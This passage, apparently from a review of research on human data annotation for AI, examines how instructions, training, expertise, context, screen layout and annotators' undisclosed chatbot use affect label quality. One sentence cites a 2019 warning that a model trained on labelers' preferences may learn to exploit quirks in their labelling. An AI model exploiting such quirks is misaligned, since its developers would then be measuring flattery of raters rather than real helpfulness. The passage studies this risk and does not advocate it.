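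Correcting a shared mistake requires some judgements from outside the crowd. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that a requester who judges a small number of items can find items nearly as good as the best available, even if most workers are unreliable and collude. The number of items the requester must judge depends on the share of reliable workers and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of workers. The paper defines reliable workers as those whose judgements match the requester's on average, so any mistakes in the requester's judgements carry over into the result.

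## What do instructions, training and expertise change?

Gold questions and majority votes deal with bad labels after annotators have made them. A requester can also try to get better labels from the start by writing clearer instructions, training annotators or hiring people who know the subject. But instructions and training teach annotators what the requester counts as right, which is a problem if the requester is wrong.

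### Clear rules against a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) tested instructions and pay in the same experiment in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They showed 307 people on Prolific 100 photographs of building entrances and asked whether each entrance was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. One group got only a vague standard, that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. Another group got full rules, which ruled out steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm, and required a handrail on any ramp. A third group got incomplete rules that left out the 2 cm limit and the handrail. Some people in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base pay if eight out of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

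| Group | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | not significantly different from full rules |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Full rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points and the bonus raised it by about two, although the bonus slowed people down more. At these speeds, someone with the full rules produces nearly as many correct labels an hour as someone with the vague standard (about 1,045 versus 1,053) but makes half as many mistakes (about 176 versus 353).

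The bonus made a significant difference only for people who had the full rules, who reached 86.7% accuracy with it. Spending longer on an image was also associated with higher accuracy under the full rules, but not in the other two groups. People who don't know that a ramp needs a handrail can't learn this by looking at the photograph for longer. These results fit Ho and colleagues' finding that bonuses helped on tasks where slower workers did better.

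The experiment's weak point is how it defined a correct answer. One of the researchers labelled the images using the same rules that the full-rules group saw, so anyone who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail was counted wrong, even if a wheelchair user would have agreed with them. Most of the improvement over the vague standard (8.8 of the 10.7 points) appeared only when the instructions included the details about doorsteps and handrails. The experiment therefore largely shows that people apply a definition better when they are told what it is.

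Laux and colleagues reply that people with the full rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that personal interpretations of accessibility aren't desirable. That is a good answer if the labels are meant to show whether an entrance meets the code. To use them as evidence of whether a person in a wheelchair could actually get in, researchers would need to compare them with wheelchair users' judgements.

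### Do written rules work for text?

Anyone told to look for a handrail can spot one, but an equally short rule about text can be much harder to apply. The rule "Prefer the answer that warns about drug interactions" would help the contractor with the warfarin question only if they recognised the interaction or had time to look it up.

One experiment with text found almost no benefit from better instructions. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to read five stories, news articles or recipes and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. When the machine was GPT-3, untrained workers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A second group read in their instructions that repetition and factual errors were useful clues, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. They were right 52% of the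 time, which was not a significant improvement.

Practice worked a little better. Workers who first guessed the source of three passages, and saw the right answer and an explanation after each guess, were right 55% of the time. Overall, this was significantly better than no training, but the difference was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Workers who practised on pairs of passages, one human and one machine-written, were right only 53% of the time.

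The practice did change what people looked at. Clark and colleagues sorted samples of 150 explanations from untrained workers and from workers who had practised on single passages. The share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%. After practice, people were looking at more useful features of the text, but they got few more answers right and still hardly agreed with one another.

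Chatbot users don't usually guess who wrote a passage, so these accuracy figures are weak evidence about preference comparisons. The explanations are more relevant. The contractor chose the dangerous warfarin answer for its warmth and layout. Three practice items might draw the contractor's attention away from warmth and layout, but they would not teach any pharmacology.

### Longer training with feedback

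Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, gave some annotators much more training. They wanted multiple-choice reading questions that people could answer and language models could not, and randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four ways of writing them. The baseline group only wrote questions. A second group also explained what made each question difficult. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds, with feedback after each one. Experts graded the tutorial and all three rounds for one of these groups. For the other, experts graded the tutorial and the first round, and the best fifth of the workers graded the later rounds.

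The researchers then measured how far people outscored two language models on the finished questions. The table covers only questions where all the checkers agreed on the answer.

| Method | Lead over RoBERTa | Lead over UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Training, mostly crowd feedback | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
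| Training, expert feedback | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $3.76 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the lead over both models. It was also cheaper than crowd feedback, even counting the experts' time, because five workers had to grade every question in the crowd version. Nangia and colleagues estimate that expert feedback cost $4.23 per question with that time included. The crowd's grades were also less consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 against 0.65 for the experts. In the crowd-feedback group, the questions got harder mainly after the one practice round that experts graded.

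It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from learning. Only the best 80% of workers continued after each round, and a fifth of the 150 who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so some of the improvement must come from dropping the weaker writers. A requester may not care whether the improvement comes from training or selection, but a company that trained and kept everyone could easily see a smaller one. The training also took each successful worker six or seven hours, for about $120 in pay, and an expert needed about half an hour per worker to grade each round.

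Harder questions were not clearly better for training models. RoBERTa did about equally well whichever of the four sets it was trained on, but the sets had around 1,500 questions each and may have been too small to show a difference. Both models are now very old, and a current one would probably answer even the expert-feedback questions easily.

Asking annotators for explanations did not by itself ensure useful ones. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were uninformative, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Nobody graded the explanations or paid extra for good ones.

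### Teachers and professional translators

The other option is to hire people who already have the skill. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared Mechanical Turk workers with three English teachers. Both rated 200 short stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose stories tended to wander off the subject. The workers had good approval records and lived in English-speaking countries. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 5, for how relevant a story was to its prompt:

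| Raters | Human stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The range in the first row comes from running the same task on three different days. On the worst day, workers rated the human stories as barely more relevant than GPT-2's, though the teachers found the difference obvious.

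However, workers also saw the difference when they had a human story next to the machine's. Much of their trouble was therefore in using the rating scale, since someone who has read only rambling stories doesn't know how low to rate them. The teachers said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle their ratings, while most workers rated only one or two. The three teachers also had the advantage of rating both sets, the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, whereas each set went to new workers. The experiment can't separate what the teachers knew about writing from what they learned by rating 200 stories.

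The teachers did seem to try harder than the crowd workers. They slowed down from 70 seconds per story to 87 when they reached GPT-2's stories, because they were trying to work out what the author meant. The crowd workers sped up, from 135 seconds to 92. Across the experiments, removing workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story removed about 42% of the ratings. Using crowd workers saved little money, since they cost $144 for 200 stories compared with $187.50 for the teachers.

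Teachers also make mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues asked two teachers to re-rate the 60 cases they had disagreed on most. In about a fifth of these, one of the teachers contradicted their own earlier rating. The two agreed on about 80% of the cases after discussing them, but flat-rate labelling rarely leaves time for such discussion.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a study of machine translation, does more to isolate expertise. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For English to German, there were ten versions of each text, three of them by people. The professionals ranked the three human versions highest, but the crowdworkers ranked one of them fifth, behind two machine translations. Linguists had produced that version by paraphrasing as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues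 think crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked them second and seventh. The crowd's favourite was a machine translation that the professionals ranked seventh. Some of this difference is noise, since the crowd's average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and each sentence had only one crowd rating but three professional ones.

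Another group of professionals used something closer to the full rules in the wheelchair experiment. They highlighted each error and gave it a category and a severity, with most major errors costing five points and most minor ones costing one. On the simple scale, the best human translation from Chinese had scored 4.34 and the best machine translation 4.03. When errors were counted, the human translation had a much clearer lead, with 3.43 penalty points to the machine's 5.03. A translator who has to mark the faulty words can't take off points just because a sentence is unusual. Crowdworkers never used the error list, so it's unknown whether it would have helped people who couldn't recognise the errors.

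These comparisons all involve systems from about 2020 or earlier. Noticing that a story has gone off topic takes patience more than training, and current models seldom make such obvious mistakes. Expertise probably matters less now for judging whether an answer is fluent and on topic, and more for finding a serious omission in an answer that reads well. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, is consistent with this. It cites a finding that crowdworkers can rate most qualities of a text, but find it very hard to judge whether the text is useful or repeats itself.

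Usefulness is what a chatbot's developer most wants to know about, and an expert who gets the facts right can still misjudge it.

### How OpenAI chose and trained its labelers

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI gave the contractor Scale AI written instructions and, as examples, about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled themselves. The company was more closely involved with the labelers for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues expected some prompts to touch on controversial or sensitive subjects, so they hired people who did well on a screening test of how they handled these. The researchers onboarded the new labelers, gave them detailed instructions for each task, and set up a shared chat room where they could ask questions.

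The screened contract labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, as they would if they judged independently and every pair of responses split them about 84 to 16. In an earlier study of summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the labelers were about as consistent as the researchers setting the task.

A comparison group from the same vendors, who never took the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than InstructGPT's screened labelers. Screening therefore didn't make the labelers more consistent than the comparison group. It may still have made them better at handling sensitive prompts, which agreement doesn't measure.

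The 2019 paper warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks in how they label. The InstructGPT team reduced that risk by using new labelers, but this protected less against quirks that come from the instructions if the new labelers read the same ones.

More recently, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quoted a Guardian report in which Google raters at the contractor GlobalLogic said that pay started at $16 an hour for "generalist raters" and $21 for "super raters". One of them said that highly educated colleagues were paid less than they were worth. The contractor evidently puts some value on super raters' skills, but the pay difference doesn't measure how much better their labels are.

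### Does training teach judgement or obedience?

Annotators who have learned the requester's rules will agree with the requester, and an outsider can't tell this agreement from being right. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, after nine months of fieldwork in China. They call accuracy "performative" because workers have to produce it and display it for the client, often by hiding how ambiguous the data are.

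For an earlier paper from the same project, *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (2024), one of the researchers worked as an intern at an annotation centre. Clients there usually demanded an accuracy rate above 95%. One worker, whom the paper calls Zimo, explained that "Accuracy means meeting clients' requirements." Finished labels went to a reviewer, then to a quality inspector, then to the client's own staff, and any of them could send the work back. Workers who fell short could face pay deductions or unpaid retraining. Some workers came to treat a machine's output as the truth and adjusted their own decisions to fit it.

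*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) argues that messages platforms sent to workers also treated an accurate response as one that matches what the client believes. One message asked for very careful and accurate responses and warned that anyone who fell short would "unfortunately be banned from the job:(". Another told workers, "We value your individual opinion", and added that someone would review each result.

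If a requester tells annotators to prefer friendly answers with bullet points, well-trained annotators will choose the dangerous warfarin answer nearly every time. They will agree with one another and pass any gold questions based on the same instructions. A nurse who kept choosing the other answer would look like the worst annotator on the project and might be sent for retraining. The fieldwork is good evidence that workers are under this kind of pressure. It doesn't show how often the pressure makes labels worse, because that would require comparing the labels with an independent judgement.

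Requesters often have good reasons to want all annotators to follow the same rule. An interviewee in Miceli, Schuessler and Yang's *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of image annotation, said that problems seldom come from laziness, and more often from people misunderstanding the requirements or interpreting them differently. Laux and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which has public standards against content such as glorified violence but also gave its moderators more explicit internal rules. Without those rules, whether a picture stayed up would depend more on which moderator saw it.

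InstructGPT's labelers faced a similar choice when a user asked for something potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues decided to prioritize helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm during training. That decision is debatable, but if each labeler had decided alone, the reward model would have learned from an unplanned mixture of 40 personal policies.

Whether rules help therefore depends on what the label is for. In *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) draw on a distinction by Röttger and colleagues between prescriptive annotation, in which people apply someone else's rule, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own view. Problems arise when a requester wants one but designs the task for the other. Zhu and Rzeszotarski imagine researchers who tell annotators only to say what would "represent a good output from a chatbot". The annotators must guess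 what the researchers mean, and the researchers may blame them for the inconsistent results.

A single preference comparison can involve both rules and opinions. When annotators compare answers to a patient on warfarin, a pharmacist should write the rule for whether an answer must mention bleeding. But annotators may have different opinions about whether the warning is clear and kind enough that she will read to the end, and training them to agree would remove the information the requester was paying for.

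## How does the situation in which a person judges change the judgement?

Whether a warning about bleeding is clear enough depends on the reader. A patient on warfarin may know that she took two ibuprofen this morning and that the pharmacy is shut until Monday, but a contractor working as a third-party annotator, who judges responses to other people's questions, has only what is on the screen. Several experiments have given annotators some of the missing information. This usually changes their labels and often makes them agree with each other more, but few of the experiments also asked the user, so it is harder to tell whether the new labels are better.

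### Who is asking, and why

Benchmark questions rarely include information about the person asking, although a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends partly on whether that person has high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o classified 76% of 3,580 queries from five test sets as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information.

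Malaviya and colleagues used AI models to write context in the form of follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". People on Prolific then compared answers from three pairs of models, with three people judging each of 100 queries per pair. Some raters saw only the query, and others also saw the context. A third group saw the context and new answers, which the models had written after being given the same context. The table gives the percentage of queries that each model won by majority vote. The rest were ties.

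| Models | No context | Raters saw context | Raters and models saw context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |

Human rankings flipped for two of the pairs, a result the paper stresses, but only in the last column, where the models had written different answers. When only the raters' knowledge changed, the same model in each pair still won, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank by half. AI judges were easier to sway, and on the same answers they preferred Gemini to GPT-4o (53% to 39%) without the context but GPT-4o to Gemini (54% to 46%) with it.

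Giving human raters the context for unchanged answers also raised their agreement by three to five percentage points, though none of these increases was statistically significant. Evaluators with context cited style, tone or length to justify their choices less often, by about five to seven points. That drop is encouraging, but context may not fully explain it. The human raters with context also had to check both answers against every item on a list before choosing, and any checklist may turn people's attention to content.

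Context matters more when the wrong advice could hurt someone. For *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), people with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients. An AI judge then scored the safety of advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without seeing the profiles. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable clients. For the least vulnerable, it scored 5 to 6, so a judge without information about the user seems to score advice as if the user were fairly robust.

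The researchers then added up to five facts about the client to the question, so that the models could adapt their advice. They tried the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention, and the ones that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap. A contractor who reads a user's real question may therefore still lack the information they need to judge whether the answer is safe. However, the exact scores depend on the AI judge, and the researchers didn't check its ratings against those of human experts.

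*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for someone. Two human annotators and an AI judge rated 990 results as outside observers. A simulated user, which had the full description of what the person needed, rated the same results, and its ratings separated successes from failures better than the outside ratings did. The simulated user was also an AI model, so this is evidence that knowing the person's needs improves ratings, but not that asking a real person would.

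### The earlier conversation

A reply can be hard to judge without the messages before it. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate one reply from each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation. In a second round, they saw a short substitute for it instead, such as the user's first request or a summary by GPT-4. The table shows how well the workers agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

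| What workers saw of the earlier conversation | Is the reply relevant? | Is it useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers who saw nothing of the earlier conversation rated more replies as relevant and useful. Siro and colleagues think these workers gave each reply the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against it. If someone asks for "another one like that", almost any film could seem sensible to a worker who doesn't know what "that" refers to. A company that shows its annotators only the last exchange may therefore get inflated scores for its model.

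Seeing the full conversation made workers agree more about relevance but not about usefulness. When judging usefulness, workers also saw what the user wrote next, which could conflict with the earlier conversation. For example, the reply might recommend a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might then say they would watch it. Workers would then disagree about whether the recommendation was useful.

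The usefulness ratings also changed a lot. Workers who saw the whole conversation and workers who saw none of it gave the same usefulness label to only 15% of the replies. With three possible labels, random picks would match about a third of the time, so the ratings had probably shifted in one direction.

People asking for films mostly kept to one preference throughout, so showing annotators only the first request works for these conversations. It saves reading time and looks like the best choice in the table. In a long chat about a sore knee, however, the user might not mention taking warfarin until the fifth message, and an annotator who saw only the first request would miss it. Siro and colleagues also had no ratings from the people who wanted the films, so they couldn't say how much context was best.

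### Users and outsiders on the same conversation

Third-party annotators' judgements can come close to users' own, but this can depend on the guidelines the annotators follow. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) reports a user study in which annotators' ratings of a system's responses had a correlation of 0.76 with users' own satisfaction under one set of guidelines and 0.32 under another. The second set required annotators to identify where a user had finished with one request and started another, and they hardly agreed on this (kappa 0.16). Annotators who can't tell what a user is trying to do will struggle to judge whether the user succeeded.

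Outsiders can also understand the user's goal and still have different tastes. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the outsider's differed by at least two points. In the conversations where users had suggested improvements, the ratings differed mainly because the user and the outsider had different levels of patience with long or short answers.

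The problem persists with more recent chatbots. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers chat with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rate the conversation. Three other workers then read the conversation and rated it as if they had been the user. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave the chatbot's side of the conversation 1 out of 5, while the three readers gave it 3.67 on average.

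The correlation between users' and outsiders' preference ratings was only 0.14 for 50 conversations about personal experiences, and 0.35 for 46 conversations about factual topics. These samples are small, and the measured 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.14 to 0.40. The outsiders also disagreed with one another (their Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25 on every question), so some of the mismatch is noise. Even so, their ratings would be hard to defend as a substitute for the users'.

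Judging what another person feels may be especially difficult. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 123 people to submit their own social media posts and label the emotions in them, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people then tried to identify the same emotions. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29% of the emotions writers had reported, averaged over the categories, while those who differed from the writer on at least two of these traits found 24%. AI models found 50%, and their labels were right about as often as people's (38% of the time).

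The list included many similar emotions, and an annotator who marked a nearby one got no credit, so these figures understate how much people understood. But the experiment does test whether strangers can recognize what a writer felt, which requesters usually assume. A sadness label in a dataset normally records how sad the post looked to a stranger.

AI judges can also miss what users care about. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes research reports tailored to a scholar's own work. The tool did well in automated tests with simulated users, but 21 real users who tried it in 90-minute interviews found nine kinds of error that those tests had missed, such as overstating how much the user knew about a subject. None of the AI judges predicted the users' satisfaction better than always guessing the most common rating would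 have, though that is quite hard to beat because users were satisfied with 73% of what they saw.

Users' own judgements also change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between answers to a query and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The study is small, but it suggests that a comparison between users and outsiders should also measure how often users agree with themselves, because an outsider can't be expected to predict a preference that the user may not hold a few days later.

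### Time to check the facts

In 2023, contractors who rated answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and interviews with workers at Appen and Accenture. The guidelines let raters judge some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and included the instruction "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to assess Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

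That instruction may be reasonable for an answer about film trivia, but for a drug dose, the label then mostly records whether the answer sounded right. According to a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Google's raters later worked on answers in fields including medicine, architecture and astrophysics, so the problem affects more than a few unusual questions.

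Experiments that change only the time allowed for checking are hard to find, but the Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking is indirectly relevant. Among raters on flat pay, those who received AI-gathered evidence were right six percentage points more often than those who had to do all their own research. The evidence saved them time but may also have included things they wouldn't have found, so the gain can't be attributed to time alone.

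Hurried annotators may also stop re-reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing one. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses at least twice. Re-reading might improve the choice, or careful people might re-read more. Going back and forth looks more like a sign of a close call than a cause of disagreement.

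### Living with the answer

A patient finds out that advice was bad only after following it, and the contractor who rates it never does. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested how well people can judge help before they use it. They gave 126 people multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by AI models. People picked the plan they thought would help them more. They were then randomly assigned one of the two plans and had three minutes to solve the question with it, using a calculator or a search tool.

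The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. People also did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the one they had rejected, so the problem wasn't just that different plans suit different people.

It was easy to prefer the worse plan. One trivia question was about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works. The first plan told people to look for his "major films" and the second for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second, but searching for that phrase led five of them to the page for *John Carter*, which didn't help. On a maths question, everyone chose a tidy-looking plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a pointless step about rounding.

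The figures probably understate slightly how accurately people judged the plans. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the experiment sometimes mislabelled which one was more helpful, which pushes any predictor's accuracy towards 50%. But GPT-4o's own success when following the plans predicted which one would help people more in 62.7% of the trivia pairs, so the measure wasn't all noise.

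People's choices also had no effect on which plan they got. They might have thought harder if they had expected to get the plan they chose, and the experiment can't show whether that would have helped. It does show that there are limits to how much replacing contractors with real users helps a requester, because users who compare two answers at first sight have the right motive and know the situation but haven't yet tried either one.

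### Five screens for the same tweets

The labelling screen is part of the situation. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people on Prolific whether tweets contained offensive language and whether they contained hate speech. Each person labelled up to 50 of the 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and only the layout of the questions differed.

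| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

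Kern and colleagues compared several screen layouts for annotation and found that one produced a quarter more hate speech labels than another. The single-screen layout gave the lowest rates of both hate speech and offensive language labels. On that screen, people could tick one box and move on, while the other layouts made them answer each question separately. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

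Kern and colleagues then trained the language model BERT separately on the labels from each of the five layouts and tested each version on a mixture of labels from all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on offensive tweets and accuracy on inoffensive ones) was 0.772 for the version trained on the single-screen labels and 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. The single-screen version's predictions also differed more from the rest. Their agreement with those of the other four versions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 to 0.75, while agreement among the other four was 0.86 to 0.90. For hate speech, the differences between the trained models were smaller and showed no such pattern.

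The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which layout produces more accurate labels. The researchers also deliberately included many tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the effect may be weaker for more typical material. But someone who saw only one of these datasets couldn't tell that a different layout would have changed the share of tweets labelled as hate speech by several percentage points.

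### Order and fatigue

The order of the questions changed the labels too. When people went through all their tweets for one label and then again for the other, they applied each label less often if it came second. For offensive language, the rate fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suggest that people were tired by the second batch. This fits the earlier evidence that annotators who do more tasks agree less and increasingly repeat the same label.

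Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because order also mattered when people answered the two questions about a tweet one after the other, with too little time between them to tire. They found slightly more hate speech when asked about it first (29.6%) than when asked about it second (28.2%). Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the gap was larger, 46.6% against 39.3%. Perhaps people who have just called a tweet offensive feel that they have already registered their objection. In the batch layouts, looking for hate speech in fifty tweets might also make ordinary rudeness seem mild, much as a very hateful post seems to make the posts after it look less hateful.

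It is less clear how far this applies to preference comparisons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no tendency to favour the first or second response, and requesters can in any case easily shuffle the two. Shuffling the items also stops the same ones from always coming last, but tired annotators will still label some of them.

### Project Lily

OpenAI now gives its annotators much more information about the user's situation than Google's Bard raters had. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the work using leaked internal documents and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors read prompts that people have typed into ChatGPT, and sometimes whole conversations. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible responses. Above the prompt, they sometimes see a "user memories summary", which outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for before and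 may include roughly where they live.

This supplies the earlier conversation and some idea of who is asking, two of the things that changed labels in the experiments. It is also sensible to write down the user's goal before assessing how well each response meets it, since outsiders who couldn't identify the goal judged satisfaction poorly. For the patient with the sore knee, the summary might show that she asked about blood-thinner side effects last month, or she might have mentioned this morning's ibuprofen earlier in the conversation.

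The contractor's summary is still a guess, though, and the patient, who could correct it, takes no part in any of the three stages. If the contractor decides that she mainly wants reassurance, reassuring answers will get higher ratings. The patient may also have left out something that matters, as Kempermann and colleagues' users would have. Only feedback from her own use of the answer could tell the contractor whether she took the ibuprofen and what happened next. A contractor who has never heard of warfarin may also read her whole history without noticing the danger.

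The added context reduces users' privacy. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the prompts reach them. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the filter that it can miss unusual identifiers and remove too much or too little. Some of the prompts Cox saw still contained sensitive details, and in some the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the matter secret. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them.

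Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on personalisation projects may see some personal information, within limits set by its policies.

Annotators often need the same details that identify a person, so better filtering wouldn't remove the conflict. If the filter deletes the name of the patient's town, the contractor can't check whether any pharmacy there is open. If users learn that strangers may read their chats, some will probably stop mentioning their medication, which will leave both the contractor and the chatbot without that information.

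## What happens when annotators use AI?

A contractor who has never heard of warfarin could paste the patient's question and both answers into a chatbot, and would probably learn that ibuprofen is dangerous for the patient. The label would then be right about the drugs, but it would record the chatbot's judgement, and the requester would think it was the contractor's. This is undisclosed use of AI. In sanctioned use, the requester builds AI into the task, usually by showing annotators a model's suggestion and asking them to accept or correct it.

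### How common is undisclosed use?

The best-known estimate is now old. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 people on Prolific to summarise abstracts of medical papers. According to their 2023 preprint, they did this on 3 July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries they already had from before ChatGPT from summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4, then ran it on the new ones. They estimated that 33% to 35% of the new summaries came from AI, depending on how they converted the classifier's scores into a total. The classifier had no information about copying and pasting, but it flagged 55% of the summaries where workers had pasted text and only 9% of the others, which suggests that it was detecting AI use.

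The researchers then tried to prevent AI use in an experiment with 720 people. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions. Asking people directly not to use AI, and showing the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy, cut it to 15.9%. A gentler request to write "in your own words" made no significant difference. People asked directly not to use AI also kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, perhaps because they avoided reusing its phrases.

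Newer estimates vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports on a five-minute survey about drones, run in July and August 2025. Suspected AI users were people who copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They made up 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

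Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study of around 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies. Fewer than 1% of the responses contained text that a person probably hadn't written, but at a thirteenth company the figure was about 16%. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed tests for AI agents, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

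These studies didn't all measure the same thing. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes between people who get some help from a model and those who give it the whole task. In one Prolific study it describes, 45% of participants copied or pasted text, but people also do that for other reasons, so the figure is an upper limit on AI use that involves copying or pasting. The choice of platform clearly matters too. None of these studies measured AI use in preference comparisons, so they give only a rough idea of how often it affects the labels AI companies buy.

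### When does copying a chatbot pay?

An annotator who is paid a flat rate and cares only about money and effort would guess if nobody checked the work, because guessing is quicker than asking a chatbot. Once someone checks the work, copying a chatbot's answers becomes the better option.

In the earlier example, an annotator earned $50 for 100 comparisons and valued their time at $15 an hour. Suppose copying a chatbot's answer takes a minute per comparison and the chatbot is right on 95% of gold questions, the same as a careful annotator. The table shows the annotator's pay minus the value of their time, with and without the $67 bonus for getting eight of ten gold questions right.

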